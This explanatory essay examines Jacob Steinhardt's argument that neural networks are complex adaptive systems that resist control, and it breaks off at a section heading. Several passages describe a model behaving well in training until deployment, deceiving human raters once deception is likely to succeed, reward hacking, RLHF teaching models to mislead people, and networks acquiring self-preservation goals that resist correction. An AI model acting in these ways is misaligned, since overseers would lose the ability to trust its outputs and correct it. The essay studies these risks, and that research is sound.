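# Jacob Steinhardt's argument that neural networks are complex adaptive systems and hard to control

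## What Steinhardt argued, and how the argument is built

Deep neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and most other current AI, learn their behaviour from data instead of having it programmed rule by rule. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, argues that these networks are complex adaptive systems, meaning systems of many interacting parts that adapt to their environment and to one another over time. Traffic, ecosystems and economies are also complex adaptive systems, and straightforward attempts to control them often have unintended results. Steinhardt expects the same of neural networks and concludes that conventional engineering alone will not make them safe. He made the case on the blog Bounded Regret, mainly in the 2022 series "More Is Different for AI" and in an April 2023 post on why complex systems are hard to control.

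Steinhardt is an associate professor of statistics at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the Hertz Foundation's profile *Jacob Steinhardt*, he works on making machine-learning systems reliable and aligned with human values. He also runs Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds public tools for understanding and debugging AI systems. He designed MMLU, a widely used test of language models' abilities, according to LawZero's page *Jacob Steinhardt*.

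### Networks, weights and training

A neural network takes an input, such as a piece of text, as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of simple units, which researchers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result on. The weights are the adjustable part, and a large language model has billions of them.

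Training, not a person, sets the values of a network's weights. It starts with random weights, then repeats three steps many times. The network produces an output, a scoring rule measures how far the output falls short (the loss), and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size.

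The first and largest stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Developers then fine-tune the same weights on a smaller set of examples, or on people's ratings of the model's answers, so that it follows instructions or declines harmful requests. In both stages, developers shape the model's behaviour only indirectly, by choosing the data and the score used to adjust the weights.

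### From emergence to forecasting

Steinhardt made the earliest version of the argument in October 2021, in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*. He was responding to a long report by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford on foundation models, their term for large models that a developer trains once and then adapts to many tasks. Steinhardt thought the report identified the right themes but did not follow them through to their consequences. It defined emergence as behaviour that a system acquires implicitly, without explicit construction, which he thought better described self-organisation. He took emergence to mean a qualitative change that results from a change in some quantity, as when ice melts on warming, and he used "phase transition" for cases where the change is sharp. He saw danger partly in the pace of change, because new capabilities had taken between six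 months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often need years or decades to respond.

Steinhardt borrowed the title "More Is Different" from the physicist Anderson (1972), who accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that a scientist could therefore work upwards from those laws to everything else. Anderson wrote that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". *Fifty years of 'More is different'*, a 2022 retrospective, illustrates the point with chemistry, which obeys the laws of physics even though nobody could infer it from them.

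Steinhardt's 2022 series opens by contrasting two ways of thinking about the risks of machine learning, which he calls Engineering and Philosophy. People who take the Engineering approach extrapolate trends from evidence about existing systems. Those who take the Philosophy approach start from the limit of very advanced systems and reason with thought experiments, such as Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that turns the planet into paperclip factories because someone asked it for paperclips. Both groups agree that systems with the wrong objectives are a growing problem, but they differ on much else. The first group concentrates on tasks that current systems do badly. The second may regard a self-driving car's mistakes in unfamiliar conditions as a temporary problem that more data will fix, and worries more about situations for which humans could not supply the data even in principle.

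Steinhardt started on the Engineering side and came to favor a mix of empiricism and philosophy. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, posted on 11 January 2022, contains the main claim about emergence. In the discussion under the post, he guessed that the field's default was 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy. He put himself at 70 to 30 and thought 30 to 70 was also reasonable. He reasoned that if trends are breaking more and more often, a forecaster who extends every trend, including that one, has to expect breaks, which undermines the extrapolation. The post lists four times, around 1995 and 2015 and then in 2020 and 2021, when more storage, computing power, data or training brought something qualitatively new.

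Steinhardt acknowledges that four cases are not many. He concedes in a footnote that selection and recency probably bias the list, and in the series' *Appendix* he calls the extrapolation "pretty sketchy". He therefore uses the appendix to look for a prior in other sciences. He finds emergence in physics, economics and computing, and nearly everywhere in biology. He considers biology the closest analogue to machine learning because evolution and gradient descent both assemble simple parts into wholes that are hard to understand. This survey moved his views about as much as the four cases did.

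For forecasters who cannot rely on trends, Steinhardt proposed using several reference classes at once in *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*, published a week later. A reference class is the set of similar cases from which one predicts how a new case will behave, and his lecture notes *Base Rates and Reference Classes* show how much the choice of class can affect a forecast. One example, from November 2021, estimates the probability that Joe Biden would still be president three years later. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full length, which gives 84%. Excluding the five presidents who had left office before the same point in their terms gives 92%, and mortality tables for a man of 78 give about 85%. These estimates are close, but the notes also cite a commentator who, before the 2016 election, put Donald Trump in a class of media-friendly candidates who "could never be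 president" and arrived at a 3% chance. Steinhardt advises using the simplest class available or averaging over many.

Complex systems are one such class in the series, and the one whose study excited Steinhardt most. *Anchor Weights for ML* gives current machine learning a weight of 4, complex systems 3, thought experiments 2, the economy by itself 0.4 and humans 0.3. Steinhardt wrote that the weight for complex systems was his biggest disagreement with other people. One reader objected that such weights mean little without a specific question, since a future system may resemble humans in some respects and not in others. Steinhardt agreed that concrete disagreements were better, but defended the list as a quick way to reveal hidden ones. The objection matters for what came later because a class that helps predict surprises may not help predict how a system responds to correction.

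### From forecasting to control

Two further posts moved the argument towards control. *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* works through a thought experiment in which a model pursues a goal of its own and can foresee that training will change it if it acts on that goal. The model's best plan is then to do what the trainers reward until they deploy it. Steinhardt doubts this exact story, since a network may not maximise any goal at all, but he concludes from it that many possible models could score well in training and still fail badly afterwards.

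*Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, from early 2023, offers two rules for predicting what will emerge. Capabilities that would lower the training loss are likely to appear, and complex strategies tend to displace simple ones as models and data grow. Steinhardt applies both rules to deception, which he defines by its effect on the human supervisor rather than by the model's intent. In his example, raters score answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer earns 6, a deceptive answer that passes unnoticed earns 6.5, and a deceptive answer that the rater catches earns 1. If deception succeeds with probability p, its expected rating is 6.5p + (1 − p), which exceeds 6 only when p is above 10/11, or about 91%. The highest-scoring strategy would therefore switch from never deceiving to always deceiving as a model's success rate rose from 90% to 92%. The numbers are invented, and Steinhardt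 adds that success rates vary from one input to another, which would make the change more gradual. The example ties emergence to control in a way the earlier posts had not, because human ratings are a main tool for fine-tuning models and deception would make those ratings less reliable. He put the chance above 50% that emergent deception and emergent optimization (choosing among a wide range of actions by their long-term consequences) would both lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without the behaviour the scores were meant to capture.

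In his April 2023 post, Steinhardt addresses control directly. He treats a network's weights and layers as its interacting components, and argues that two hallmarks of complex adaptive systems make them hard to control. The first is feedback loops, in which a part's effect on others comes back to change that part. The second is emergence, which he now defines differently, as behaviour at one scale that does not easily reduce to behaviour at smaller scales. This is closer to what complexity scientists mean by the term. In *Emergence*, a review covering fields from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) defines it as a whole having properties its parts lack, which need not involve growth in size.

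Steinhardt credits the perspective in large part to Dan Hendrycks, who was an early proponent of it as a doctoral student in his laboratory. In a 2022 essay, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside also count deep networks as complex systems, but unlike Steinhardt they focus mainly on changing another complex system, the AI research field, including its funding, incentives and safety culture. In his later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, Hendrycks (2024) treats both AI systems and the societies around them as complex systems.

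Steinhardt takes the idea of an emergent goal from John Gall's 1975 book on how systems fail, later titled *The Systems Bible*. An emergent goal is an outcome that a whole system acts to bring about even though no part or designer set it as the aim. An ant colony, for example, finds food and defends itself while each ant follows simple rules. Steinhardt thinks two such goals, self-preservation and growth, recur across many systems. He also cites Gall for the maxim that large working systems usually grow out of small working ones.

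According to the post, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 produced the examples of complex systems and the reasons each is hard to control, and it helped with the safety lessons; Steinhardt edited its text and wrote the rest. The examples therefore illustrate a view he already held and are not a survey of how often control fails.

### The argument in steps

Put in order, the reasoning of April 2023 runs as follows:

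1. Complex adaptive systems show emergence and feedback loops.
2. Emergence and feedback loops make straightforward attempts at control misfire.
3. Deep neural networks are complex adaptive systems.
4. So standard engineering, which relies on reliability, modularity and redundancy, will not suffice to make them safe.

Steinhardt's argument depends mostly on how emergence and feedback make attempts at control fail. Parts that respond to one another may adapt to an intervention and cancel it, as when a new road built to ease congestion fills with new drivers. Feedback loops can also amplify a small change into a large effect. There is no obvious place to intervene in a system whose order arose without a central controller, and changing one part achieves little when several do the same job.

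Steinhardt then takes the three engineering virtues in turn. A government can make a public campaign more reliable by testing its message on many audiences, but a counterculture may still form against it. Modularity is hard to maintain when parts interact. The branches of the United States government have separate powers, but over time they have adapted to one another and extended their reach. Redundancy, which protects a machine against the failure of one component, makes a complex system harder to analyse and change.

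Steinhardt's argument depends on two meanings of "emergence". The first is that a system's behaviour does not reduce to its parts, which makes the system harder to control because an engineer cannot trace a failure to a component. The second is that new behaviours appear as a system grows, which is the evidence of emergence Steinhardt uses when he argues that neural networks are complex adaptive systems. A network can show the second without the first, because it might gain an ability as it grows that researchers can still trace to a few components.

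Steinhardt's conclusion is weaker than the phrase "hard to control" may suggest. He calls engineering a useful lens that misses an important part of the picture, and he proposes additional safety measures, which would be pointless if he thought control was impossible. He also wrote that the worst difficulties, resistance to change and emergent goals, were "not yet commonplace" in deep networks in 2023, and he expected them to arise later.

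The conclusion also does not follow from the 2022 series, which is about predicting what models will do. A system can change abruptly with scale and still be controllable. Steinhardt's own example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium that Enrico Fermi built in Chicago. The pile would do nothing with 56 layers, but a 57th would let it sustain a reaction that could kill everyone nearby if left alone. Fermi knew the threshold, had cadmium rods ready to absorb neutrons, and ran the pile at half a watt for several minutes before shutting it down. Steinhardt argued that AI researchers lack both Fermi's theory and his instruments. That gap in knowledge could close without networks becoming any less emergent.

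In another post in the series, Steinhardt even leaned the other way, arguing that empirical findings often survive phase transitions and that once a model is proficient at a task, fairly weak signals about how it should behave in a new situation will push it in the right direction. The argument needs two more premises to get from surprising models to uncontrollable ones: that networks, or networks together with the people who use them, resist correction, and that developers cannot make up for this by trial and error. The 2022 appendix gives some reason to doubt the second. It places machine learning nearer to biology and physics than to economics, because researchers can so easily run controlled experiments on networks. Three of the four main examples in the 2023 post (traffic, financial markets and culture) come from human society, where such experiments are hard to run.

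## Emergence: new behaviour that appears with scale

Steinhardt first offered four quite different episodes as evidence of emergence. The earliest concerns the falling price of storage. Warren Weaver proposed statistical methods for translation in 1949, but IBM did not publish a statistical translation model until 1988. That model was trained on 2.87 million sentences, which would have been hard to work with a few years earlier. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars. The next episode came around 2015, when faster hardware and larger datasets made very deep networks practical. These networks do worse than simpler algorithms when data is scarce but much better when it is plentiful, and they made most of the hand-engineering in machine translation obsolete.

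The 2020 case is GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could translate after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to. Its score on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones, rose from 5 to 25 between the versions with 100 million and 400 million parameters (weights). The 2021 case is grokking, which Power and colleagues (2021) described in *Grokking*. They trained networks on artificial arithmetic and logic problems. After 1,000 steps, the networks solved every training problem but almost none of the problems held back for testing. Test accuracy rose suddenly after about 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by 1 million.

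Of these, only GPT-3 gained an ability by growing. Grokking comes from training the same network for longer, and cheap storage and computing mainly changed which methods researchers chose. The list is therefore better evidence for the loose claim that more of some resource often leads to something new in AI than for a claim about what happens inside a network as it grows. Steinhardt left out several ambiguous cases, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero acquiring many chess concepts at around the 32,000th training step, and he offered to bet that there would be more phase transitions.

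Steinhardt uses a prior from biology to try to make up for his short list of examples. Haemoglobin transports oxygen efficiently because the amount it binds changes nonlinearly with the supply, and a small molecule could not bind oxygen this way. A genome needs a molecule as long as DNA because shorter ones have too few possible states. Even a fruit fly, whose eyesight is near the minimum for detecting objects, needs 16,000 cells per eye. These examples show that size makes new functions possible in living things, but they are hand-picked too. They leave out the properties that stayed the same as organisms grew, so nobody can use them to estimate how often new functions emerge. They are also weak evidence about whether new functions appear abruptly, since evolution had a very long time to produce each one.

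### Predicting what will emerge

Steinhardt's first rule for anticipating which new abilities will appear is that abilities which lower the training loss tend to do so. Few-shot learning fits this rule well. A model that can work out the task from the preceding text will predict the next words better, so training favours the skill even though no one set out to teach it. Arithmetic fits too, because some of the training text contains sums.

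The rule works less well for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Steinhardt needed his other rule to explain this ability, that complex strategies displace simple ones as models improve. Small models do worse when they reason step by step, because mistakes in the earlier steps throw off the later ones, while large models do better. Both rules mostly explain abilities that researchers had already seen, which is an easier test than predicting new ones.

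Deception is the case where Steinhardt used the rules to look ahead. His threshold of 91% for p, the chance of escaping detection, followed from ratings of 6, 6.5 and 1. More generally, if a good honest answer earns h, an undetected deception u and a detected one c, the threshold is

p* = (h − c) / (u − c).

The threshold is quite sensitive to the ratings. It falls to 5/6, or 0.83, if raters give an undetected deception 7 instead of 6.5. It falls to 0.73 if the question is so hard that the best honest answer earns only 5 while an undetected deception still earns 6.5. The second case is worrying because people will most want AI's help with questions they find hard to judge.

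The switch is also less sudden if success rates differ between inputs. Suppose the rates are spread evenly within ten points of the average, and the threshold is 91%. A model that averages 80% would not gain from deceiving on any input, while one that averages 85% would gain on about a fifth of them, and one that averages 90% would gain on 45%. This is still a steep rise, but a developer who tested often enough could see it coming. Evidence on the related problem of reward hacking is also mixed. Steinhardt cites Pan and colleagues, who found that it sometimes began abruptly as models grew, and Gao and colleagues, who found that it followed smooth curves.

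Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues, including Steinhardt, later tested part of the idea on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is fine-tuning on people's ratings. Subjects had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known answers. Fine-tuning made the models better at convincing the subjects but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that subjects accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and 18.3 on the programming task.

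That share corresponds roughly to p in Steinhardt's example, and ordinary training for approval raised it without anyone intending to. This is good evidence for the direction of his argument. However, the experiment compared models before and after fine-tuning, not models of different sizes, so it does not show whether deception appears suddenly as models get larger.

### Whether the jumps depend on the metric

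Researchers have argued about whether such jumps are real at all. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, held that many of them come from how people score the answers. Exact-match scoring, for example, gives credit only if every token is right. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each one right independently with probability q. It then gets the whole answer right with probability q¹⁰:

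| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model family could climb the left-hand column at a steady pace and still look useless for several sizes before it suddenly took off.

Three-digit addition, a standard example of a jump, shows how much this can matter. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters gets 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion gets 8%, and one with 175 billion gets 80%. If every answer had four digits, and the model got each digit right or wrong independently, those scores would correspond to 32%, 53% and 95% of digits correct. Counting digits this way, and allowing for the thirteenfold gap in size between the last two models, removes most of the jump.

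Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, reviewed later work on this dispute and concluded that smoother metrics remove some jumps but not others. One kind of remaining jump appears when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting weights. The runs can split into two groups, one with the ability and one without, and averaging them produces a gradual curve that doesn't describe any individual model.

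Smooth metrics also have a practical limitation, because a program with one wrong token in ten usually does not run, and someone who asks for a sum wants all the digits. But a developer who tracks accuracy per token may be able to see a useful ability coming, even if it arrives suddenly for users. In the deception example, the chance of escaping detection also improves gradually, and the model switches strategy suddenly because training favours whichever one scores higher. That jump does not come from a researcher's choice of metric. To get a warning of it, a developer would have to measure how well a model could deceive before it had any reason to.

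Several of the forecasting methods that Berti and colleagues survey rely on finding an underlying quantity that changes smoothly with scale. With PassUntil, researchers have a small model attempt a task until it succeeds, so they can distinguish a success rate of one in ten thousand from zero. Other methods use easier proxy tasks, or forecast the pretraining loss and then infer the ability from it. Berti and colleagues report that pretraining loss predicts performance on later tasks, but that the relationship can break down completely when the test material differs in kind from the training data. Safety researchers most want forecasts for these unfamiliar situations.

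### Emergence as a help to control

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell object both to the evidence for jumps and to how machine-learning researchers use the word "emergence". They write from complexity science, the field from which Steinhardt takes his reference class. In their view, a surprising or sudden improvement is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They consider a system emergent when its parts organise so that a much simpler, larger-scale description is enough to predict its behaviour. Fluid dynamics, for example, uses bulk quantities such as mass and pressure to predict how water flows, without tracking individual molecules. Engineers can build a bridge without quantum mechanics for the same reason.

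Emergence in this sense helps people control a system. Krakauer and colleagues write that such descriptions "provide levers for control and design", and that without them people could influence the world only by intervening on its most basic units. Steinhardt's second step, that emergence makes straightforward control go wrong, therefore does not hold for emergence as complexity scientists understand it. He can still define the word his own way, but then he can't rely on the experience of complexity science to show that his kind of emergence makes control harder, and has to show it some other way.

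This may not help us control neural networks, because Krakauer and colleagues doubt that language models have much emergence in their sense. Training adjusts every weight individually to fit a huge body of human text, so an impressive ability might be a large collection of learned special cases with no simpler description. One of the better candidates for emergence they discuss is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found what looked like a compact internal model of the board, but a later study described it as a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the network uses the board model to choose moves. Krakauer and colleagues also cite Anthropic researchers who found that even simple responses from a language model depend on massively complex mechanisms.

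If that is right, large models may be hard to control because they have too little emergence rather than too much. Steinhardt's conclusion would still hold, but for a different reason. Having useful large-scale variables to act on also does not guarantee good control. Krakauer and colleagues' examples of such variables include unemployment and interest rates, which support economic theories they call imperfect, and Steinhardt lists economies among the systems that respond badly to simple interventions.

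Grokking turned out to be a case where researchers did find the simpler description. Nanda, Chan, Lieberum and colleagues (2023), again with Steinhardt as a co-author, took apart a small network that had grokked in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The network's task was to add two numbers a and b and give the remainder after division by 113. It did this by representing the numbers as sines and cosines at a few frequencies w and combining them with the school identity

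cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb.

It then scored each possible answer c by cos w(a + b − c), which is largest when c is correct. This description let the researchers measure the mechanism as it formed. The mechanism built up gradually while test accuracy was still poor, and accuracy improved suddenly later, as training removed the answers the network had memorised.

One of Steinhardt's four examples of a break was therefore a fairly smooth process internally, and it ended in something simple. It would be rash to generalise from this, because the network was tiny, its task had a neat mathematical solution, and the researchers worked out the measures of progress after they had seen the jump. But the example shows that a sharp change in behaviour can have an understandable mechanism.

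### Findings that survive a change of scale

Although new behaviour emerges with scale, Steinhardt argued that empirical findings often still hold after phase transitions, and he gave several cases. One is adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes, often invisible to people, that cause a network to make mistakes. Researchers discovered them in 2013, a year after the network that began the modern era of deep learning, and as far as Steinhardt knew in 2022, they had affected every neural network since. The main partial remedy, training on such examples, had also stayed the same. Another case is data efficiency. From about 2016, researchers found that pretrained networks needed fewer examples to learn a new task, and that more pretraining reduced the number further. Extending that trend far enough leads to few-shot learning, which Steinhardt himself used as an example of a phase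 transition.

This complicates the earlier argument more than Steinhardt acknowledged, because the same event can break a trend or continue it, depending on which quantity the forecaster was plotting. It also shows again that predicting a system's behaviour is different from controlling it. One of the most reliable facts about neural networks is that they fail on adversarial examples.

Steinhardt took an example from biology, the phage group, whose members studied viruses that infect bacteria when most biologists worked on more complex organisms. Some colleagues doubted that anything so simple could teach them much. The group's discoveries included restriction enzymes, which genetic engineering came to depend on, and Jacques Monod later studied the bacterium E. coli and worked out how genes are regulated. Much of this also held for humans, who have some 30 trillion cells. Steinhardt anticipated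 the objection that all life shares an ancestry, which neural networks do not, and thought it had some force. One reader added that the phage group already knew a good deal about the larger organisms it hoped to explain. An alien who had seen only E. coli might conclude that intelligent beings reproduce by splitting in two. Anyone who uses present models to predict much more capable ones seems to be in the same position. Steinhardt thought measurement would fail against a deceptive AI far cleverer than its examiners, and concluded that developers must avoid building one.

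He also proposed a test of whether findings about networks generalise. It would be evidence that they do if the emerging science of machine learning uncovered important, robust phenomena within five years, by early 2027, and these survived repeated phase transitions. He was optimistic, but said the discoveries might come from interpretability or engineering instead.

### The 2026 break in the loss trend

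Pretraining loss is a strong candidate for such a phenomenon. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed it as a shared measure of progress. He reports the loss as log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

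According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores mean that the models gave the correct next token a typical (geometric mean) probability of 37%, 40% and 47% respectively. A modest improvement in prediction accompanied a large change in what the models could do, much as Steinhardt would have expected.

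The pace of improvement also changed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across OpenAI's models, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Extrapolating the earlier trend would have greatly underestimated the later improvement.

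This may not bear out Steinhardt's forecast that trends would "break more and more often". A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the trend broke because a company caught up, not because a threshold was crossed. This explanation fits the record reasonably well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Don't Worry About the Vase, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that loss had barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also relays a concern from the philosopher Toby Ord that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

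Abilities improved a great deal during the years when the loss was nearly flat. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says more generally that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. This is a gap in Steinhardt's first rule if "training loss" means only the pretraining loss.

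Breaks are also hard to count. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, roughly doubled in 2024, and that Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. He suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which the two companies adopted at different times. This record can be read as three breaks in about two years, or as one change of method and one recovery from a stall. Steinhardt was right that extrapolation would fail in important ways, but the evidence for his stronger claim, that breaks are becoming more frequent, is weak. The recent breaks seem to result at least as much from new methods and company decisions as from scale.

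The weak point for the five-year test is the link between loss and particular abilities. Loss has remained a useful measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete, which is the kind of robustness Steinhardt hoped for. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI now expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, where a typical correct token would get a probability of about one half.

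## Feedback and adaptation: whether neural networks belong with traffic, ecosystems and economies

Steinhardt relies mainly on feedback loops and cases from outside AI to argue that neural networks will resist correction, not just surprise people. His April 2023 post names four properties that make control difficult: adaptivity, nonlinearity, self-organisation and redundancy.

### How control misfires

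Traffic adapts when new highways fill with new drivers. A population of bacteria adapts to an antibiotic because the drug kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Firms adapt to a government's cap on pollution when some of them move to countries with laxer rules.

Steinhardt emphasizes nonlinearity and long chains of effects more when he discusses ecosystems and financial markets. For example, a park brings in a predator to reduce an invasive species, and the predator eats native species too. A central bank lowers interest rates to encourage growth, but investors take more risk, and their buying inflates a bubble that later bursts. The direct effect may be what the planners wanted, but the damage comes a few steps later.

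Culture is hard to control because it is self-organising, with nobody running it. If a government promotes conservation, fashion brands may borrow its message to sell clothes. Redundancy makes traffic hard to control too. When a city diverts cars from one street, nearby streets do the same job and fill up instead.

These properties can have opposite effects on an intervention. Adaptivity and redundancy tend to cancel it, while nonlinearity can make even a small intervention do far too much. Control gets much harder when nobody knows which to expect, because they can't tell whether to intervene more strongly or more gently.

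Steinhardt thinks the usual engineering remedies fail for related reasons. Modularity lets an engineer test or replace one part without disturbing the rest, but only if the parts interact in a few known ways. A commenter on LessWrong objected that Steinhardt, in his example of the United States government, never asks how much worse things would have gone without the separation of powers. This objection seems right, because imperfect separation can still prevent most of the harm.

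The argument that redundancy makes a system hard to control is stronger. Engineers know about an aircraft's backup parts because they designed them in. In a self-organised system, duplicates form without anyone tracking them, so disabling one part and seeing no change proves little about what that part does. Steinhardt cites work by Wang and colleagues showing that neural networks, too, often learn several copies of one function.

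His most ambitious claim is that complex adaptive systems acquire goals. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, he writes, society seemed to have a "goal" of keeping the reproduction number R (the average number of people whom each infected person infects) close to 1. People took fewer precautions when cases fell, which raised R, and became more careful when cases rose, which lowered it. Many policies therefore had surprisingly little effect. The example shows a system resisting change, but calling this a "goal" adds little, since a thermostat holds a room's temperature steady in much the same way.

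Self-preservation and growth, the two goals that Steinhardt finds across many systems, are more worrying. Evolution explains them in living things, and something similar may explain them in companies and bureaucracies, because organisations that did nothing to survive have mostly disappeared. Gradient descent keeps whatever lowers a network's loss, so training does not select for survival in this way. Steinhardt suggests that a network could instead develop these goals by learning to optimise for some aim, then resisting change or seeking power because that helps with the aim. This requires the network to have such an aim, and the examples of ant colonies and bureaucracies are weak evidence that it would.

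### A road that slows everyone down

Traffic allows a more exact test of this reasoning. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can lengthen everyone's journey. Suppose 4,000 drivers want to get from Start to End and can go through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End each take T/100 minutes, where T is the number of cars on that road. The roads from A to End and from Start to B always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

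Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to drive. The first driver to try it goes from Start to A to B to End in about 40 minutes, and others follow. Once all 4,000 do so, the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody can do better by switching back, because either old route would now take 85 minutes, but closing the link would save everyone 15 minutes.

A toll on the link also works, and it shows how control can fail at one setting and succeed at another. Say x drivers use the link and the rest split evenly between the old routes. Each variable road then carries 2,000 + x/2 cars. A trip over the link costs 40 + x/100 minutes plus the toll τ, which is also in minutes, and a trip by either old route takes 65 + x/200. For tolls between 5 and 25, drivers settle where the two costs are equal, which gives

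x = 200(25 − τ).

| Toll, in minutes | Drivers using the link | Average driving time, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 80 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 80 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 72.5 |
| 15 | 2,000 | 67.5 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 65 |
| 22.5 | 500 | 64.7 |
| 25 or more | 0 | 65 |

A toll of 5 minutes would have no effect, and a city that tried it might give up on tolls. If the city knew the equations, it would set the toll at 22.5 minutes and do slightly better than by closing the link. The example supports Steinhardt's claim that straightforward interventions backfire, but it also shows that a planner with a good model can control a system whose parts adapt. Nobody has a model this good for a large neural network.

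### New roads and a toll in practice

Steinhardt writes that new highways make congestion worse, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) studied 228 US metropolitan areas between 1983 and 2003. Simply comparing cities with more and less highway would mislead, because governments may build roads where traffic is already growing, or to help cities in decline. Duranton and Turner therefore used a 1947 interstate plan, 1898 railway routes and explorers' routes from 1835 to 1850 to predict which cities would have more interstate highway for reasons unrelated to recent demand.

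Duranton and Turner found that 10% more interstate led to about 10.3% more driving on it. The standard error is about 1.1 points, so congestion could have become slightly worse or slightly better. They set aside Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows traffic by changing the routes drivers choose, as "pathological". Most of the extra traffic was new driving by trucks and households, and at most a tenth of it came from other roads. As Steinhardt would expect, the added highways did not relieve congestion, although they did let people make more trips.

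Duranton and Turner concluded that charging drivers was the main remaining candidate for reducing congestion. New York began charging them in January 2025. Cars pay $9 a day to enter the busiest part of Manhattan at peak hours, according to *Impact of New York City’s Congestion Pricing Program*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Using Google Maps data, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* that the charge raised speeds in the zone by 11%. Traffic also moved faster outside the zone, especially on roads drivers use to reach it.

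Nonlinearity helped here. Where roads are crowded, removing a few cars speeds up all the rest, so a modest fall in traffic brought a large gain. Adaptivity helped too, since a toll only works if drivers respond to it, and newcomers who might have filled the empty space have to pay as well. One speaker on a panel that New York University held said the early results were exactly what the models had predicted, according to NYU Tandon's *Has New York’s congestion pricing reduced congestion?*

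The congestion charge sped up ambulances, a side effect that public debate had mostly overlooked. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, compared ambulance runs on either side of the zone's boundary at 60th Street. Travel times inside the zone fell by 63 to 70 seconds, or about 5% to 6%, as Fortune (2026) reported, and there was little sign that the delays had shifted to the area just outside it.

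The evidence that the charge reduced pollution is weaker. *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026), from the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), reports 27 million fewer vehicles in the first year and a 22% fall in pollution in the zone. But Cook and colleagues found little effect on air quality, so the charge probably did not cause much of that fall. People have also had only a year or so to adapt, whereas Duranton and Turner measured changes over decades. Still, New York's results suggest that traffic can be deliberately controlled.

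### Whether the cases were chosen for failure

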